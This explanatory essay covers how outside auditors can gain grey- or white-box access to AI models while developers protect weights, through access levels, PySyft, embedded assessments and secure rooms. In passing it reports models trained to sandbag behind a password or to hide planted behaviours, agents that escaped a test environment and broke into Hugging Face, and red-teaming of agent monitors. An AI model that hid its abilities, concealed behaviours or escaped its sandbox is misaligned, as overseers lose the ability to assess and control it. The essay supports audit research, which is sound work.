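# Giving outside auditors deep access to AI models without exposing the weights

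## What auditors need to see and what developers protect

An AI audit is a structured test of a model, or of the company behind it, that looks for risks and checks the company's claims. Outside auditors, who test models they do not own, depend on the access the developer gives them. Most developers of leading models keep them on their own servers and sell answers over the internet, so an auditor can send questions and read the replies, as any customer can. Some of the strongest tests also read or alter the numbers inside the model. Developers hesitate to allow this because anyone who copies the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, has the model itself. Researchers have built or proposed several ways to give auditors deeper access while protecting the weights, from supervised work on the developer's premises to calculation on encrypted models.

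### One prompt through a model

A language model is a large file of numbers plus a program that does arithmetic with them. Llama 3.3 70B is a convenient example because its owner, Meta, publishes the file and two auditing experiments described below used it. The file holds about 70 billion numbers, called *weights*, which are set during training and stay fixed while the model answers questions. At two bytes each, they take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

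Suppose a user types "The capital of France is". The program cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), here five of them, and looks up a list of 8,192 numbers for each. It then passes the lists through 80 layers in turn. Each layer does some arithmetic with its own share of the weights and adds the result to what came in:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + f(hₗ; Wₗ)

Here hₗ stands for the lists entering layer l, Wₗ for that layer's weights, and f for the arithmetic set by the model's architecture. The h's are called *activations*, and they differ for every prompt. This short prompt produces about 3.3 million numbers (5 × 80 × 8,192), counting only the lists that leave each layer. Some patterns in the activations correspond to recognisable properties of the text. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect one such property, for instance whether the model is producing a statement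 it represents as false.

After the last layer the program turns the final list into one score for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens the model knows. These scores are the *logits*, and a standard formula converts each logit z into a probability:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If "Paris" had a logit of 20 and "Lyon" had a logit of 15, "Paris" would be e⁵, or about 148, times as likely. The program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. A customer usually sees only the drawn tokens, and so must estimate probabilities by sampling repeatedly. If a model gives a particular one-token answer 1% of the time, an auditor needs about 2,500 runs to estimate that rate with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, but can calculate it from a single run with access to the logits.

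*Gradients* come from running the calculation backwards. The auditor picks a quantity of interest, such as the model's error on a chosen answer, and computes how much it would change if some other number changed slightly. Gradients with respect to the input guide a search for prompts that break the model's safeguards. Gradients with respect to the weights show how to retrain it, and *fine-tuning* consists of many small steps of that kind on a modest set of examples:

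W ← W − η · ∂L/∂W

Developers fine-tune models to make them polite and cautious, while auditors fine-tune them to find out whether a suppressed ability is still there.

### Degrees of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts access by how much of a model an auditor can reach. With black-box access, the auditor sees only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as activations or token probabilities, and white-box access covers everything, including the weights. The paper also describes *de facto white-box access*, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model indirectly but cannot copy its weights. In its table of audit techniques, de facto and full white-box access allow the same attacks, interpretability work and fine-tuning, and differ only in whether the auditor can copy the model. Auditors rarely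 need to do that, and it is what developers fear. It is less clear whether an interface can allow all the other techniques without exposing the weights, since outsiders can sometimes work out parts of them from what an interface returns.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to give outside auditors "appropriate" access, but does not define the term. To make it more specific, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels, each including everything in the level below.

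| Level | What the auditor can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Query it, including early snapshots and versions without safety training or filters; read its written reasoning | Topics in the training data, the standing instructions given to the model, a list of safeguards, assertions about internal test results | At least 20 business days |
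| AL2, grey-box | Fine-tune on the auditor's own data; change how tokens are drawn; read log-probabilities and safety-filter responses | Settings for tools and sampling; the methods behind internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, white-box | Read and change activations; use gradients and full logits; fine-tune towards an objective the auditor defines; inspect the filters directly | Detailed make-up of the training data; full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

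Charnock and colleagues match the levels to the code's three standards ("best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes), though they expect to revise this reading. Practice lagged behind even the lowest level. They report that outside auditors had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, and wrote in January 2026 that outside auditors had not yet piloted white-box access on any closed model.

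The access labels are not consistent. Charnock and colleagues list activations among the things grey-box access can include, but their AL2 doesn't include them, so an auditor who wants to read activations needs AL3. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as a white-box technique, but AL2 already allows it. If an audit report describes the access only as "grey-box", readers can't tell whether the auditor could read activations or fine-tune the model.

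### Whether outputs are enough

The 2024 paper argued that black-box tests are not enough for an audit. A model accepts so many possible inputs that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of them, so they have to guess which ones matter. They miss failures their guesses don't cover. The standard example is a backdoor, a behaviour that only a particular hidden trigger sets off. A finite number of black-box tests can therefore show that a fault exists, but not that it is absent. The tests also don't help much with finding a fault's cause. The model's own explanation is unreliable, because language models' accounts of their decisions often do not match the process that produced them.

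Casper and colleagues illustrate the alternative with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. An auditor who worries that a model treats conservatives and liberals differently can compare as many answers as the budget allows. But if no classifier could tell from the model's activations which kind of user was speaking, that would be much stronger evidence that the model does not adjust to politics. Even then, the classifier may have failed because it was too simple. A classifier that succeeds is rather weak evidence that the model treats users differently, because a model may register a user's politics without acting on them.

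*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) describes an experiment in which examining outputs failed to reveal a fault. One group of researchers prepared five models and trained two of them to sandbag, or hide their real ability on certain tests unless a password appeared in the prompt. The sandbaggers copied a weaker model's answers, so their failures looked like ordinary incapacity. The three honest models could be given odd habits, such as using double negatives, to draw suspicion. A second group spent 160 person-hours auditing the models with transcripts, prompting and probes, and classified only one of the five correctly. It missed a sandbagger and accused all three honest models. The probes had correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the odd habits also triggered them.

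The auditors then had another 80 person-hours in which they could fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to bring out the full ability of both sandbaggers. It also raised the scores of some honest models, so the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly. But auditors assessing dangerous abilities usually want to know the most a model can do, and fine-tuning showed them this without their having to decide whether the model was honest. Taylor and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may bring out the abilities of password-locked models more easily than those of a model that hides them for reasons of its own. Both sandbaggers also came from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B.

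Later evidence gives less support to the 2024 argument. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret geopolitical loyalties, in each of 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses named the behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool was black-box and reached 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied passages, which the target continued as raw text. White-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. One white-box tool,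 which adds a direction associated with honesty to the activations, cut overall success to 22.3%.

These numbers measure how well the tools worked when used by one small agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, on a tight budget. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence on their own but did not help the agent, which ignored them or could not separate the useful evidence from the noise. A stronger agent might do better. The best tool also required more than chat access, because the auditor has to be able to give the model text without the usual conversational format. Its advantage largely disappeared on the models with the toughest training. Even so, the results leave reading activations unproven as a way to find unknown faults. The evidence for fine-tuning is stronger, at least for measuring abilities.

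### What each side keeps private

Developers protect the weights above all. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars. Anyone who obtains the weights gets the product of that spending and can fine-tune the safeguards away. Developers also guard the architecture, meaning the number, size and type of the layers. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, so a rival who learned the design would save a significant amount of money. The inference code, the program that runs the weights, reveals the architecture to anyone who can read it, and may contain sampling procedures that developers use to get better answers from the same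 model. Developers also protect their training methods, their training data and the workings of their safeguards.

Auditors also have information to protect. If their test prompts reach the developer, the prompts can end up in training data, and the next model will score well because it has memorised them. Prompts about cyberattacks or weapons may also be dangerous in themselves. Methods and scoring rules need protection because a developer could use them to make its model perform better during the audit. Bucknall and colleagues illustrate this with Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test and changed the engine's behaviour during the test. An AI developer would not need to detect the test, because it normally knows when auditors are at work and controls the model throughout.

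Bucknall and colleagues write the conflict in set notation. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E what the evaluator (the auditor) requires from the owner; let P_E and R_M be the same things with the roles exchanged. A mutual privacy problem exists when both overlaps contain something:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

Activations fall in the left-hand overlap, and the auditor's prompts fall in the right-hand one. The developer has no obvious need to read the prompts, but it wants assurance that the auditor is keeping to the agreed rules. The easiest way to get that assurance is to watch the audit, which exposes the prompts.

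Testing through the developer's own servers favours the developer, because the auditor has to trust a promise that nobody is logging the session. For that reason, the organisers of ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies commit not to view, retain or train on test inputs and outputs without the auditor's consent. It also suggests that auditors plant marker data in their test sets, which could later reveal whether a model had trained on them but would not stop a company from doing so.

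Auditors may find less when they keep their methods secret from developers. After an early audit of one of its models, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped the auditors find more if they had known more about the auditors' approach. Bucknall and colleagues respond that giving auditors deeper access and better information about the model would bring many of the same benefits while keeping them independent, though they would have to rediscover some things.

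LLaMA, an earlier Llama model, shows what developers fear. In February 2023 Meta announced the model and offered its weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not recall the files, and within days hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Apollo Research's summary of the 2024 paper its staff co-wrote, calls the fear that weights will be stolen or published serious and important.

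But Meta sent complete copies of LLaMA to many recipients, whereas an auditor working through an interface or in a guarded room never holds the file. The leak shows that a release cannot be undone, but it is weak evidence of how often a few vetted auditors would cause a leak. Charnock and colleagues think a leak by such auditors is unlikely, and Casper and colleagues suspect that trade secrets may be more likely to escape through a developer's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

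Any arrangement for deep access therefore raises three questions. The first is what it protects and from whom. An interface on the developer's servers protects the weights from the auditor but does not protect the auditor's prompts from the developer, and a machine run by a third party may have to protect both from its operator. The second is how much computing time and staff it requires, and how many working days it takes out of an audit that may last only a week. The third is which internals the auditor can use. A system can hide the weights completely but return only a test score, which gives the auditor less to work with than AL1 does.

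## Structured access and structured transparency

Developers who sell access to models on their own servers already let outsiders use a model without receiving a copy. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named this practice and gave reasons for it. Structured access is a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, which the developer sets up to prevent harmful use and to stop users from getting around its limits by modifying the system or building a copy.

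Structured access relies on a weights file being both information that people can copy and inspect and, on the right computer, a tool that writes essays or classifies posts. A developer can let others use the tool without giving them the information. Shevlane thinks that publishing only part of the information works badly. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users couldn't generate text until they replaced that code, and those who found a substitute online then had full use of the model. Developers also can't take back what they have published, but they can close a user's account.

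The controls in this scheme are meant to prevent much of what auditors want to do. Fine-tuning modifies the model, and reading activations reveals knowledge that could help someone rebuild it. Shevlane suggested that an outside researcher could send the developer a program that performs an interpretability analysis, and the developer would run it and return the results. Alternatively, the developer could open a deeper interface to trusted researchers who promise not to share anything useful for copying the model. Shevlane left open how deep that interface could go, such as whether researchers could study single neurons or only the activations of whole layers.

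### What researchers need from an interface

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, tried to find out what outsiders would actually use. They recorded the kinds of access behind 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. They sort access to a model into four activities:

- *Sampling* means sending prompts automatically and collecting the outputs, sometimes with the logits and a choice of how the program draws tokens.
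- *Fine-tuning* covers training on example answers, towards an objective the researcher writes, or by rewarding good outputs.
- *Inspecting* means reading weights, activations or gradients.
- *Modifying* means changing the internals while the model runs, for instance setting one component to zero to see what the model does without it.

A fifth category covers material beyond the model itself, such as training data, snapshots from earlier in training, related models of other sizes, and details of the architecture.

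Researchers' access to models depended heavily on their employer. Of the 37 papers from private firms, 26 studied only models that the firm had built or otherwise had inside access to. Only one of the 18 academic papers did. None of the 44 papers on interpretability or on making models follow their users' wishes relied solely on a developer's interface, while 5 of the 15 papers on evaluation did. Seven interviewees, all at universities, said the models they could get determined which projects they took on. One gave the example of variable binding, a model's ability to remember which word a letter like x stands for. The largest closed models did this easily, but the open models that outsiders could examine internally were not very good at it, which made their inner workings less worth studying.

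Interviewees thought that sampling was enough for many evaluations, preferably with fine-tuning as well. For interpretability, one said, "you'd need everything". Another thought that researchers could map some structures inside a model without seeing the actual numbers. For example, an interface could train a probe on activations and return only the finished probe, or switch off a component without disclosing its previous value. But a third interviewee pointed out that any such interface would still reveal a good deal about the architecture, such as the number and size of the model's parts.

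Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a "research API", a programmable interface for outside researchers. Its core features are logits and a choice of sampling methods, stable model versions, fine-tuning, families of related models, and better information about the models. These do not include reading or changing activations, although the two had found that interpretability depends on both. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still described existing interfaces as too shallow and inflexible for much research and evaluation.

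### Five properties of an information flow

Structured access concerns what people can do with a model, while structured transparency, an idea from the study of privacy, concerns what they can learn. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) say in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* that a system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, set beforehand, about who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with the knowledge. A sniffer dog, for example, tells the police whether a bag contains explosives but nothing about the other contents.

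Trask and colleagues give three reasons why most information is harder to handle. Whoever receives a copy can do what they like with it. Facts also come in bundles. For example, a driver's licence that proves the holder's age also shows their address. And if people appoint a trusted overseer to look at everything, someone has to watch the overseer. Trask and colleagues break the task of avoiding these problems into five properties and illustrate each with a posted letter.

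| Property | What it guarantees | In the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People can process information without seeing it | The envelope |
| Output privacy | Whoever receives the result cannot work back from it to the inputs | Leaving private matters out of the text |
| Input verification | People can check that the inputs come from a source they trust | The signature |
| Output verification | People can check that the processing ran properly | An unbroken wax seal |
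| Flow governance | Nobody can change the intended use without the agreed consent | A safe with a combination lock |

### One audit with each property missing

Suppose a developer has an unreleased model and an auditor has 400 secret questions about dangerous biology. They agree that both will learn only the number of correct answers, and that neither will see the other's secret. The true count is 310.

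Without input privacy, either the developer or the auditor has to reveal its secret. If the developer sends the weights, the auditor has the model. If the auditor sends its test questions to the developer's servers, the developer can train its next model to fail those questions without removing the underlying ability. Both could instead trust a third party, but that party would hold both secrets and would itself need oversight.

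Output privacy fails when the result reveals more than the two sides agreed to. A count from 0 to 400 can take 401 values, so it carries at most log₂ 401, or about 8.6 bits, while a file the size of Llama 3.3 70B holds more than a trillion. The model's full answers would carry far more than the count. The developer could guess many of the questions from them, and with enough answers the auditor could train an imitation of the model. Activations carry even more. The short prompt about France in the previous section produces about 52 million bits of activations if each number takes two bytes. Not all of those bits carry information about the weights, but the figure shows why output privacy is much harder to promise for an audit of the internals than for a score.

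Without input verification, the developer could load a version of the model trained to forget biology, score 90, and sell the original. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, would help. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, suggest recording submissions on a blockchain, a shared log that nobody can quietly edit. That would show that the file had not changed since the developer registered it. To show that customers were using the same file, someone would also have to check the fingerprint on the developer's commercial servers. The developer needs assurance too, because 400 prompts that it cannot read might be attempts to extract trade secrets.

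Without output verification, the developer's staff can run the right model on the right questions, get 310, and report 90. An auditor who cannot see the run cannot detect the false report, but watching the run may expose the weights. To verify outputs, Tlaie and Farrell propose zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a calculation is correct without revealing anything else about its secret inputs.

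Even with the other four properties in place, an audit without flow governance depends on both sides behaving well. The developer could stop the run once the score looked bad, and the auditor could replace the counting program with one that outputs the weights. To prevent this, neither side should be able to change or end the run alone.

Some information flows need only some components of structured transparency. Trask and colleagues think a scheme for analysing household energy use could do without verification, since nobody involved gains by falsifying the data. A developer gains a lot from a good audit result, so an audit needs both input and output verification.

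### How PySyft handles a request

Several of the people behind the 2020 paper worked at OpenMined, the nonprofit that develops PySyft, a free software library for answering questions about data that the questioner cannot see. The procedure appears in a 2023 tutorial, OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*:

1. The developer starts a server and loads a dataset, along with a mock copy that has the same size and columns but invented values.
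2. The auditor opens an account, downloads the mock copy, and writes and tests a program on it.
3. The auditor submits the program with a description of the project. The request covers that program and the named dataset only.
4. The developer reads the code, can test it on the mock copy and discuss changes, and then approves or refuses.
5. If the developer approves, the auditor downloads the result of running the program on the real data.

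OpenMined compares PySyft with the US government's secure research centres, where researchers enter a building without their electronics, write an analysis and leave, and an employee later runs the code and sends them the results. PySyft lets researchers submit their analysis without travelling. It also differs from an ordinary interface, which supports only the queries its designers foresaw.

In the tutorial, the dataset is a log of prompts and answers from GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, and the auditor wants to measure how toxic the answers are. The developer chooses the data, runs the program, looks at the result and places it on the server for the auditor to collect. OpenMined calls this the simplest of five possible setups and says that the auditor has to trust the developer not to fake or swap the assets. More elaborate setups would add verification.

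Judged by the five properties, the simple version gives the developer input privacy but gives the auditor little, because the developer reads the auditor's code. Output privacy depends on the reviewer. Reviewing a single toxicity score is manageable, but a table of activations would be much harder to judge, because a reviewer cannot easily tell what someone could reconstruct from millions of numbers. The simple version has no verification, and only the developer can approve or refuse a program.

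### The Christchurch Call trial

On 15 March 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. New Zealand and France responded by launching the Christchurch Call, in which governments and technology companies promised to act against terrorist content online and to review algorithms that might lead people to it. In September 2022 New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft began a project with OpenMined to let outsiders study those algorithms, and Microsoft pledged $500,000. RNZ (2022), New Zealand's public broadcaster, asked whether the project could achieve much without the biggest platforms.

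By the end of the first phase in November 2023, OpenMined had installed PySyft at two companies, the French video site Dailymotion and Microsoft's LinkedIn, according to its case study on a UK government website. Four researchers took part, three in the United States and one in Britain. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) reports that they analysed more than 80 million data points across the two platforms without seeing any of them. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) also mentions a similar collaboration with Twitter, which OpenMined's case study does not list.

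At Dailymotion, the data linked each video's title and tags to how strongly the company's algorithm had recommended it. The researchers asked whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. They wrote their code using mock data and submitted it with an explanation of the method. Dailymotion staff reviewed the proposal and let the code run. The researchers found that highly suggestive videos did not get disproportionate promotion.

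LinkedIn provided about 70 million rows, each recording the post at the top of one user's feed in one session. It also required differential privacy, a way of adding random noise to results so that they reveal very little about any one record, as OpenDP, the project whose software the researchers used for this, describes. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. An analysis A is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

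Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

A small ε means that the result would have been nearly as likely without any one record. For a simple count, adding noise of about 1/ε is enough. At ε = 0.1 the count is off by about 10, which hides one person and hardly matters in 70 million rows. Each query uses up part of a total ε budget, which LinkedIn set and PySyft enforces. According to the case study, results from both platforms had this protection, though Beers and Toner mention only human review at Dailymotion.

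The researchers also found that LinkedIn spread recommendations more evenly than Dailymotion, where the top 10% of videos received 75% of recommendations, according to OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*. None of the questions listed there concerned terrorist content. The trial was mainly a test of the software, and most of what is known about it comes from OpenMined, which made the software.

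OpenMined concluded that "privacy, security, and IP are no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight of AI systems. That goes well beyond the evidence. The four researchers worked with logs of what two recommendation systems had done, at companies that had volunteered. Nobody ran a model on new inputs, let alone read its activations. The case study itself says that PySyft was not ready for trials on private data without OpenMined's help. (OpenMined has since used it in trial evaluations with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.)

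The noise that differential privacy added to protect LinkedIn's users would not protect weights either. Tlaie and Farrell suggest that differential privacy could keep auditors from inferring a model's structure, but it works by hiding one record among many. An audit studies the model itself, so noise heavy enough to conceal which model produced a result would also conceal what the auditor wanted to know.

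### Who approves the requests

Both frameworks leave the developer in control of access. Beers and Toner note that in OpenMined's deployments up to early 2025, the owner could approve or deny every question, so a company could refuse the audit most likely to embarrass it. *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes current approaches to outside access as "largely dependent on private companies". Better technology doesn't solve this problem. Trask and colleagues warn that a system can enforce an information flow perfectly even when that flow serves only its designers.

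In response to the charge that structured access concentrates power, Shevlane argues that publishing a model lets each person use it as they wish but gives the public no say over how others use it. To share that power, governments or independent bodies would have to set the rules of access, and they could require developers to allow a minimum of outside interpretability work. Bucknall and Trager suggest that a board independent of the company's own research could decide on each application for access. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends that policymakers create an independently mediated access programme.

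OpenMined's reply is a technical one, in which several parties, which it calls shareholders, could load their secrets into a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that its operator should not be able to read. Software in the enclave would run a program only if all the shareholders agreed. Secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs, can enforce the same rule without special hardware. Under this rule, neither the developer nor the auditor in the biology audit could change the scoring program after the auditor had approved it.

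Shared vetoes prevent tampering, but a developer with a veto can still refuse to approve a program. If approval instead required any two of the developer, the auditor and a regulator, the auditor and regulator could overrule the developer. They could also approve a program that extracts the weights, so few developers would voluntarily load a model on those terms.

For that reason Beers and Toner want legislation as a backstop. They point to the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a US bill that would require social media companies to share internal information with researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted. The foundation, not the company, would decide which projects went ahead. As they describe it, the bill covers social media companies, so an AI developer could still turn an auditor away.

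## Auditors working inside the developer's own systems

A developer can refuse an auditor, but it can also bring the auditor into its offices and provide more access than any interface allows. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to do this in autumn 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this an *embedded assessment*: outside auditors get access similar to an employee's to the developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working on its premises. Because the auditors come to the developer, the weights stay where they are. Inspectors already work this way in nuclear plants, banks and meat factories.

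The first visits were short. In March 2026 one staff member of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly open the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

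In September the chief executives of both companies promised auditors more access. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded auditors, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would give auditors "employee-like access".

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their internal tools are roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Сизов's report for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team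 as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

Access that matches a risk team's may not let METR read activations or open the weights, because a company can keep its most valuable files from most of its own employees. Сизов mentions laptops, desks and tools, but neither weights nor activations.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models free of charge, mostly to analyse the data. METR concluded that Anthropic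 was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

Auditors could not have answered that question through an interface to a model, because the evidence was in the company's records. They did not need to read activations either, so the assessment provides little evidence of how deeply an embedded auditor can look into a model. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Most of the work came before the October announcement, however, so the six people now in the building may have more access. Both developers can remove confidential material from what their auditors publish, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

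### Four auditors at OpenAI

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. They are METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models. The general rule, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is that auditors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs.

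The terms differ a good deal among the four. In the table, a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training, and reinforcement learning is training that rewards good outputs.

| Auditor | Task | What it can open or run |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Find out whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether its safeguards would notice | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints; training data and test results; monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged; tools and computing power for its own tests |
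| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples from that run's checkpoints; transcripts from training and testing; monitoring records |
| Transluce (six weeks) | Judge how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests work | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; their raw written reasoning; selected tests, old transcripts and safety documents |
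| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | Its own interpretability platform, applied to the models' internals |

Most of this gives the auditors more information about the model rather than deeper access to it. On the scale that Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce seem to have roughly AL1 access to the models, and access to the records that is closer to AL3.

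Goodfire is the exception, since its job is to analyse the models' internals, but it is also the least like an auditor. OpenAI says Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers to use in making safety improvements, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. So in OpenAI's first phase, the organisation with the clearest access to activations had the weakest duty to report to the public.

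Transluce has published the most detail on working conditions, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff work on site for six weeks from early December, on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides. OpenAI first reviews and approves each person, and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. OpenAI pays for the computing power but does not pay Transluce. The staff can use some of their own tools and tests on the models and can ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, and can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce does not mention whether OpenAI records what Transluce's staff do, but OpenAI owns the machines and could. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

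Contact with staff is also limited. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI gives Apollo Research a list of approved employees, and the auditors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that auditors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

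Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but does not think it meets Altman's promise, and the published terms support his view. The difference between the two companies may be smaller than it looks, because OpenAI and its auditors have published their restrictions in some detail, while the public knows Anthropic's arrangement mainly through a general comparison between the auditors and its employees.

### Whether any auditor has held the weights

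OpenAI lists "model checkpoints" among the resources its auditors may receive. A checkpoint contains a full set of weights, so this could mean that auditors can open the weights. But METR's terms mention *sampling* checkpoints, which means sending prompts and reading the replies, and auditors can do that without access to the weights file.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that many auditors "require (and receive)" direct access to weights for certain high-stakes tests, such as training probes on activations, steering a model by changing its activations, and reading exact token probabilities. The paper does not name any auditor or model, but adds that such access tends to go only to auditors with deep relationships with the developer. Its example is people who work as the developer's employees, and who are therefore not outside auditors.

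The same paper states more precisely that, to its authors' knowledge, no outside auditor has received an unencrypted copy of a frontier model's weights in order to keep a benchmark secret. This doesn't rule out that one has received a copy for some other purpose. Half of the paper's authors work at Google, and they may know of cases that no company has announced.

In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues reported a lack of white-box pilots. Goodfire's work at OpenAI may change that, if its platform can read everything in the models. But no outside auditor seems to have been publicly named as holding the weights of a closed frontier model.

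### A supervised secure room

Developers worried about theft could do something stricter than give auditors a desk and a company laptop. Patent litigants in the United States often let the other side's experts read secret source code on an *air-gapped* computer (one cut off from all networks) in a locked room, with limits on what they can print. An AI audit could follow a similar procedure.

1. Before the visit, the developer vets each auditor by name. Both sides agree in writing which model the auditors will test, which methods they may use and what kinds of result they may take away.
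2. The auditors send their programs and test questions ahead. The developer's security staff scan them, check that they do not hide copies of data in their output, and load them onto the machine.
3. At the door the auditors hand over phones, laptops, watches and storage devices. A guard records who enters and when.
4. Inside, they work on an air-gapped machine with its ports blocked. The model is already loaded, and the machine logs every command.
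5. A supervisor stays in the room. The auditors can train probes, compute gradients or fine-tune a copy of the model, provided that everything they produce stays on the machine.
6. When they finish, they choose the notes, charts and summary figures that they want to keep. A reviewer opens each file, approves or refuses it, and copies the approved ones to a clean drive.
7. The developer keeps the logs, so that both sides can look up later what happened, and deletes the fine-tuned copies.

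Such a room largely solves the output-privacy problem that makes remote access to activations difficult. The auditors can study the activations there and leave with a few paragraphs about what they found, and the reviewer can refuse to release any raw numbers.

The size of the weights also makes them hard to smuggle out. The weights of Llama 3.3 70B take up about 140 gigabytes, while a 100-page report in plain text takes up about 300 kilobytes, so it would take more than 450,000 such reports to carry them. But a trade secret can be short enough for an auditor to remember, such as the number of layers in a model or an unusual training trick, and a search at the door won't find it.

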